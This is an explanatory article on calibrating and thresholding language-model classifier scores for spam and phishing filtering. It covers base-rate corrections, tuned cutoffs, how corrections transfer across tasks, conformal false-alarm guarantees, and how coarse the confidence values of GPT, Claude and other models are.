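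A user who doesn't know the share of spam can try to estimate it from unlabelled scores. The standard method starts with a guess, corrects every score with the formula, uses the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Afrin and Shihab tested it on written confidence that an answer is right, where the base rate is the share of right answers. When they changed only this share, the method lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, while correcting with the true shares lowered it to 0.173. When they moved between real tasks, the corrected scores were worse than the raw ones in 49% of cases, because more than the base rate had changed.

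Counting the spam in a random sample of messages is safer. If 10 of 500 are spam, the true share is probably between about 1% and 3.5%. The probability that the message scored 0.9 is spam is then between about 0.08 and 0.25, which is a wide range but well below 0.9.

### Moving the cutoff instead

A user who only needs to decide which messages to block can move the cutoff without changing the scores. Deußer and colleagues used 1,000 labelled examples per dataset to find the cutoff with the best F1 score, then applied it to new texts. For tasks with several labels, they chose a cutoff for each label. Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all labels before calculating F1, while macro-F1 averages the labels' separate F1 scores.

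| Task | Jev 1.13.0 | Qwen 3.8 27B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair terms of service, UNFAIR-ToS (micro-F1) | 0.499 → 0.748 | 0.582 → 0.757 | 0.302 → 0.510 |
| Emotions, GoEmotions (macro-F1) | 0.243 → 0.353 | 0.255 → 0.323 | 0.211 → 0.267 |
| Jailbreak requests, ToxicChat (F1) | 0.717 → 0.833 | 0.743 → 0.726 | 0.542 → 0.680 |
| Toxic requests, ToxicChat (F1) | 0.786 → 0.793 | 0.779 → 0.793 | 0.703 → 0.735 |
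| Void German contract clauses, AGB-DE (F1) | 0.204 → 0.204 | 0.000 → 0.179 | 0.066 → 0.142 |

Tuning the cutoffs helped most on tasks with many rare labels, where Jev's probabilities were far too high. Jev's best cutoffs for the 28 emotions had a median of 0.86. Jev's result on the contract clauses did not change, because its scores rank the clauses poorly. Qwen's result on jailbreaks got slightly worse, so even a cutoff tuned on 1,000 examples may not suit new texts. Deußer and colleagues did not tune a cutoff for spam.

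Khan and Misri found that setting a separate cutoff for each group of questions can work almost as well as correcting the scores. They wanted Laya to answer as many questions as possible while being wrong on 10% of those answers. Laya answered only 6.9% of the questions with one cutoff on the original scores, 46.3% with one cutoff on scores corrected separately for each group, and 45.4% with a separate cutoff for each group and no correction. The benefit came from treating the groups separately, though the error rate in the last two cases was slightly above 10%.

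A cutoff suits one decision and one judgment of how harmful each kind of error is. A user who later decides to delete spam instead of flagging it has to find a new cutoff, whereas with calibrated probabilities they could calculate it directly from the new harms. Anyone who reads the scores or passes them to another program also needs them to be calibrated.

### When the prompt, model or mail changes

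Afrin and Shihab ran the largest test of whether a correction still works on a different task. In their main experiment, eight open-weight models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters judged whether answers were correct and wrote a confidence between 0 and 1. The answers came from eight tasks, including mathematics, summarising and programming. They fitted each correction on 24 answers from one task and tested it on another, which gave 448 combinations. They also fitted corrections on 16 answers from the new task. The average Brier score before correction was 0.414.

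| Correction | Source of the labels | Average change in Brier score | Cases where it did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt | One other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic | One other task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature | All seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 answers from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | 16 answers from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

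Sixteen labels from the new task were more useful than a larger number from elsewhere. Platt scaling transferred worse than temperature scaling, probably because its intercept absorbs the share of right answers in the old task, just as a spam filter's intercept would absorb the share of spam in the old mail. In a fifth of the Platt fits, the slope was almost zero, so the correction gave every answer nearly the same score.

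The success of temperature scaling here is modest. Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the best correction in the table reached only about 0.243. These small models were so overconfident that pulling every score towards 0.5 was bound to help. Correction can do more harm to better models. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task did harm in 55% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an uncorrected Brier score of 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on another task raised its Brier score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling with 16 labels from the new task lowered it by 0.052.

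Smaller changes also weaken a correction. When Khan and Misri fitted temperatures on six of their seven test sets and applied them to the seventh, the average ECE of the four question groups fell from 0.143 to 0.099. It fell to 0.073 when all the sets contributed labels. With the seventh set left out of the fitting, ECE rose on two of the seven sets, one of which contained texts in twelve languages. Khan and Misri also put the texts in capital letters, as spammers sometimes do. Laya's accuracy fell from 68% to 50% and its average ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.260. A histogram correction fitted on the original texts lowered the ECE to 0.169, and one fitted on the capitalised texts lowered it to 0.116.

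There is less evidence on how well a correction works if the prompt changes after fitting. Estienne and colleagues expect it to work less well, for instance if someone adds examples to the prompt, but they did not test this. Their expectation is plausible, since rewording a request considerably changed Jev's calibration on FrozenLake.

A new version of the model can need a different correction even for the same messages. Khan and Misri fitted temperatures for 30 retrained versions of Laya. On questions with three to five options, the best temperature ranged from 1.03 to 2.08, compared with 0.75 for the original model. Applying the original's correction to any of these versions would have sharpened scores that needed softening. Khan and Misri advise fitting a new correction for every version. This is practical only if the user keeps a set of labelled messages and the provider tells users when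 the model changes.

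## False alarms and thresholds with GPT, Claude and BERT

An email filter should block few legitimate messages. The score cutoff determines this false-positive rate, but a model that writes out its scores may use few distinct values, which leaves few possible cutoffs. In *ConformalGuard* (October 2026), Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing. Claude used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression did not change either model's results. A conformal threshold, which ranks each new email among known legitimate ones, kept false alarms below a 1% target, but GPT-4o then missed more than 40% of the unwanted emails.

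### The emails and the scores

The study used 39,935 emails from four public collections: Nazario, Phishing Pot, SpamAssassin and Enron-Spam. Bista and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 26,202 of them and used another 3,742 for validation. They set aside 2,000 legitimate emails for the conformal threshold and tested all three models on the remaining 7,991, of which 4,080 were phishing or spam.

Fine-tuned BERT produced 1,176 different scores, while the two zero-shot models, Claude and GPT-4o, mostly produced round numbers. Both used every multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 1, as well as 0.95. Claude also produced 0.05 and 0.85, and GPT-4o also produced 0.99.

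Neither model ever gave a score between 0.3 and 0.7, where one would expect to find the most doubtful emails.

### Why rescaling changes no decisions

The first line below shows Claude's eleven scores between 0 and 1, with a bar marking a cutoff between 0.85 and 0.9. The second line shows the same scores after temperature scaling with T = 2.

```
Original  o--o--o-----o-----o-----------------------o-----o--o|-o--o--o
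T = 2     o----------o---o----o---o-----------o---o-o|-o---o----------o
          0                                                           1
```

Most of the scores change, but the same three remain above the threshold. Moving the threshold within a gap between scores has no effect, because no email has a score there. Emails with the same score also still share a score after temperature scaling or isotonic regression. Eleven distinct scores therefore allow at most twelve ways to divide the emails, including flagging all of them and flagging none.

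Bista and colleagues used the validation emails to choose a cutoff for each of three sets of scores, the original and two corrected versions, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. For Claude, all three versions had a recall of 93.8% and a false-positive rate of 4.0% on the test emails. For GPT-4o, all three had a recall of 88.7% and a false-positive rate of 1.5%.

### How a conformal threshold works

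A conformal threshold needs a set of n emails that are known to be legitimate and played no part in building the filter. The filter scores all of them. For a new email x with score s(x), the user counts how many of the legitimate scores sᵢ are at least as high:

p(x) = (1 + number of legitimate emails with sᵢ ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

Suppose 15 of 2,000 legitimate emails score at least as high as the message about the parcel. Then p = 16 / 2,001 = 0.008. The filter flags the message because p is no higher than the target α of 0.01. This p measures how unusual such a high score would be for a legitimate email, not the probability that the message is legitimate.

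The method guarantees that

P(p(x) ≤ α | x is legitimate) ≤ α

The guarantee assumes that the new legitimate email is exchangeable with the collected ones, which means any ordering of these n + 1 emails is equally likely. The new email is then equally likely to take each rank, so it lands among the top 20 of 2,001 about 1% of the time. Ties make p larger, so the filter flags fewer emails.

The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the scores aren't calibrated. It also holds whatever the share of phishing in the inbox, because it concerns only legitimate mail. But it doesn't cover recall, so a filter that flags nothing would also satisfy it.

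In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) note that the guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of legitimate emails. A user has only one set, so the actual false-positive rate may miss the target. With a 1% target and no tied scores, 95% of sets of 2,000 emails give an actual rate between about 0.6% and 1.5%. With only 100 emails, the actual rate exceeds 2% about 13% of the time. Bates and colleagues also give a stricter method whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of sets, such as 95%, though it may miss more of the emails it should flag.

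Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 legitimate emails. With n legitimate emails, the smallest possible p is 1 / (n + 1), so the filter needs at least 999 of them before it can flag anything at a target of 0.1%.

### Results at a 1% target

| Model | Recall, validation cutoff | False-positive rate, validation cutoff | Recall, conformal | False-positive rate, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
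| Fine-tuned BERT | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

With the conformal threshold, Claude's false alarms fell from about 156 to 31 of the 3,911 legitimate test emails, but it missed about 510 unwanted emails instead of 253. GPT-4o raised only a tenth of the false alarms that the 1% limit allowed. It gave about 1,370 test emails the same score, the next one below the threshold, and roughly 55 of them were legitimate. The filter had to flag all of these emails or none, and flagging them would have broken the limit.

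The results for other targets show how few steps the zero-shot models offer. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate.

| Target | BERT | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.8%, 0.1% | 4.0%, 0.0% | 56.4%, 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 99.2%, 0.3% | 72.9%, 0.2% | 56.4%, 0.1% |
| 1% | 99.5%, 0.6% | 87.5%, 0.8% | 56.4%, 0.1% |
| 5% | 99.9%, 5.2% | 87.5%, 0.8% | 88.7%, 1.5% |
| 10% | 100.0%, 9.7% | 97.0%, 6.0% | 95.3%, 6.7% |

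Coarse scores also limit how finely a security team can grade its responses. Bista and colleagues propose blocking an email automatically when p is at most 0.005, sending it to a specialist when p is between 0.005 and 0.01, and sending it to an ordinary analyst when p is between 0.01 and 0.10. GPT-4o has the same cutoff for targets of 0.5% and 1%, so no emails would go to the specialist.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the conformal method for Claude. If the 1,705 legitimate validation emails resembled the test emails, Claude's validation cutoff would have flagged about 68 of them, four times as many as a 1% limit allows. Chance can't explain such a large difference. A likelier cause is how the study handled ties. It describes setting cutoffs at a percentile of the validation scores. If many emails share the score at that percentile, flagging all of them exceeds the 1%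 limit.

A user could avoid this by counting the false alarms at each possible cutoff and keeping the lowest cutoff that stays within 1%. For Claude, this would probably have led to the same cutoff as the conformal method. Bista and colleagues note that someone who knew the test labels could match the conformal result with an ordinary cutoff. The conformal method adds a guarantee before any test and a rule that handles ties safely.

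### Averaging repeated runs

Bista and colleagues also ran GPT-4o at a temperature above zero, so that the same email could get a different score on each run. The table compares these runs at the 1% target.

| GPT-4o scores | Distinct values | Recall, conformal | False-positive rate, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run without sampling | 10 | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| One sampled run | 33 | 28.5% | 0.49% |
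| Average of three sampled runs | 105 | 73.2% | 0.51% |

Averaging three sampled runs raised recall from 28.5% to 73.2% with almost the same false-positive rate. The improvement over the run without sampling is smaller, from 56.4% to 73.2%, and comes with more false alarms.

The single sampled run had three times as many distinct values as the run without sampling but only half its recall. More values are useful only if they reflect real differences between emails, and some of the extra ones were probably noise. If a few legitimate emails get very high scores by chance, the cutoff has to rise above them, and the filter misses more phishing. Averaging each email's scores over several runs reduces this problem. A legitimate email with scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2 averages 0.43, while a phishing email with 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9 averages 0.92.

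Averaging also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues. When the model wrote one percentage per text, the five most common values covered 96% of its answers. Averaging four percentages reduced that share to 42% and raised the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones from 0.691 to 0.705. The expected calibration error (ECE) hardly changed, from 0.184 to 0.187, and the cost almost quadrupled.

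Drawing a random number for each email splits ties with less computation. This raised GPT-4o's recall to 80.0%, with a false-positive rate of 1.1%. The filter flagged about 73% of the emails that shared the problematic score, chosen at random. Two runs with different random numbers disagreed on 7% of all emails, which would be hard to justify to someone whose message the filter blocked.

### False alarms per 10,000 emails

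About half the test emails were phishing or spam. If the share is 2%, as Bista and colleagues assume in one analysis, 10,000 emails contain 200 unwanted messages and 9,800 legitimate ones. In the table below, the BERT false alarms are their figures, and the other numbers are calculated from the test results.

| Model and cutoff | Unwanted emails caught, of 200 | Legitimate emails flagged, of 9,800 | Flagged emails that were unwanted |
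|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, validation | 199 | 83 | 71% |
| BERT, conformal | 199 | 58 | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, validation | 188 | 391 | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, conformal | 175 | 78 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, validation | 177 | 150 | 54% |
| GPT-4o, conformal | 113 | 10 | 92% |
| GPT-4o, average of three, conformal | 146 | 50 | 75% |

With Claude's validation cutoff, two thirds of the flagged emails would be legitimate, compared with 4% on the balanced test set.

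For Claude, the conformal cutoff avoids about 313 false alarms but misses 13 more unwanted emails, or about one for every 25 false alarms avoided. It is the better choice unless missing an unwanted email is more than about 25 times as harmful as a false alarm. For GPT-4o, the conformal cutoff avoids only about two false alarms for each additional unwanted email it misses. It is therefore a poor choice for a team that worries about missed phishing, and Bista and colleagues also advise against it.

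For BERT, the conformal cutoff avoids about 25 unnecessary reviews per 10,000 emails (95% interval 10 to 43) and hardly changes recall.

### What the emails can't show

BERT's lead over the zero-shot models is not a fair measure of their abilities, because BERT was trained on emails from the same collections as the test emails. A simple classifier based on word frequencies identified an email's collection with 97.7% accuracy. Nazario and Phishing Pot contain only phishing, so recognising either collection can be enough to label an email correctly. BERT may have learned to recognise the collections, which would not help in a real inbox. Claude and GPT-4o were not trained on these labels for the study, but their earlier training data may have included the older collections.

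The labels also didn't quite match the prompt, which asked for the probability of phishing even though 71.3% of the positive examples were spam. A model that correctly judged a watch advertisement to be harmless spam and gave it a low phishing score was counted as missing a positive example. Some of the missed emails may therefore reflect this mismatch rather than the models' ability to detect phishing.

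The conformal guarantee can fail when legitimate mail changes. Bista and colleagues set BERT's threshold with Enron emails and tested it on legitimate SpamAssassin emails, where the false-positive rate was 2.1% instead of the 1% target. When the datasets were swapped, GPT-4o reached 1.7%. Claude stayed below 1% in both directions. If 3% of an inbox's legitimate mail changes to a kind not in the calibration emails, the limit on false alarms rises from 1% to as much as 4%.

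Both zero-shot models were old by late 2026, so their recall is weak evidence of how current models perform. The problem of tied scores depends less on accuracy, and newer measurements show that it persists.

### How coarse newer models' scores are

In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) counted how many distinct confidence values nine models wrote on up to three yes/no tasks. The count ranged from 1 to 13, with a median of 6. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 6 to 9 values, GPT-4.1 mini used 6 on every task, and GPT-5 nano gave the same confidence every time.

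Larger models use more distinct confidence scores but still favour a few. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested models on exam questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions. GPT-5.2 used 21 of the 101 possible scores, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 17. GPT-5.2 gave a score of 95 on 42% of questions, and its three most common scores accounted for 85% of the total. Gemini gave a score of 100 on 68% of questions but got only 79% of those right.

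A count of distinct values can therefore make scores look finer than they are. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, propose a better measure:

effective number of levels = 1 / P(two randomly chosen texts get the same score)

A filter that uses 21 values but gives one of them to 90% of emails has only about 1.2 effective levels. When Gondara and colleagues had three open-weight models rate answers from 0 to 100, the models used 33 to 37 values but had only 7 to 10 effective levels. By the same measure, the shares that Dai and Wang report imply at most about four effective levels for GPT-5.2 and two for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

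Asking for more digits does not help. When Sun and colleagues requested three decimals, the models ranked the two classes worse in all six tests. Combining ten queries per text with weights learned from labelled examples gave a median of 228 distinct values, but ten rewordings of the question improved the ranking in only 9 of 25 cases. The gains were mostly in weaker models, and some stronger ones got worse. In Dai and Wang's tests, every model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual scale from 0 to 100.

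A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even when a confidence threshold barely improves accuracy. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) prompted a small Gemma 2 model for its confidence in 10,705 answers. The scores took eight distinct values and had an ECE of only 0.07. With a cutoff of 0.5, 82% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 80% of all answers.

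Some recent Claude models use the confidence scale differently. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 spread its confidence over the full range on 200 multiple-choice questions. In November 2026, *EarthRecord* tested AI agents on questions about satellite images. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in only 1.9% of its answered runs, compared with 41.3% for GPT-6 Sol and 45.4% for GPT-6 Astra. At that confidence level, all three were right at least 96% of the time. A spam filter that blocks at 0.9 might therefore block very little after a switch from GPT-6 to Claude, even if both models recognise spam equally well.

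A search found no count of how many distinct scores the GPT-6 models or Claude Opus 5.5 produce on a classification task. Users can measure this without labels by scoring a few hundred of their own emails and counting how many get each score.
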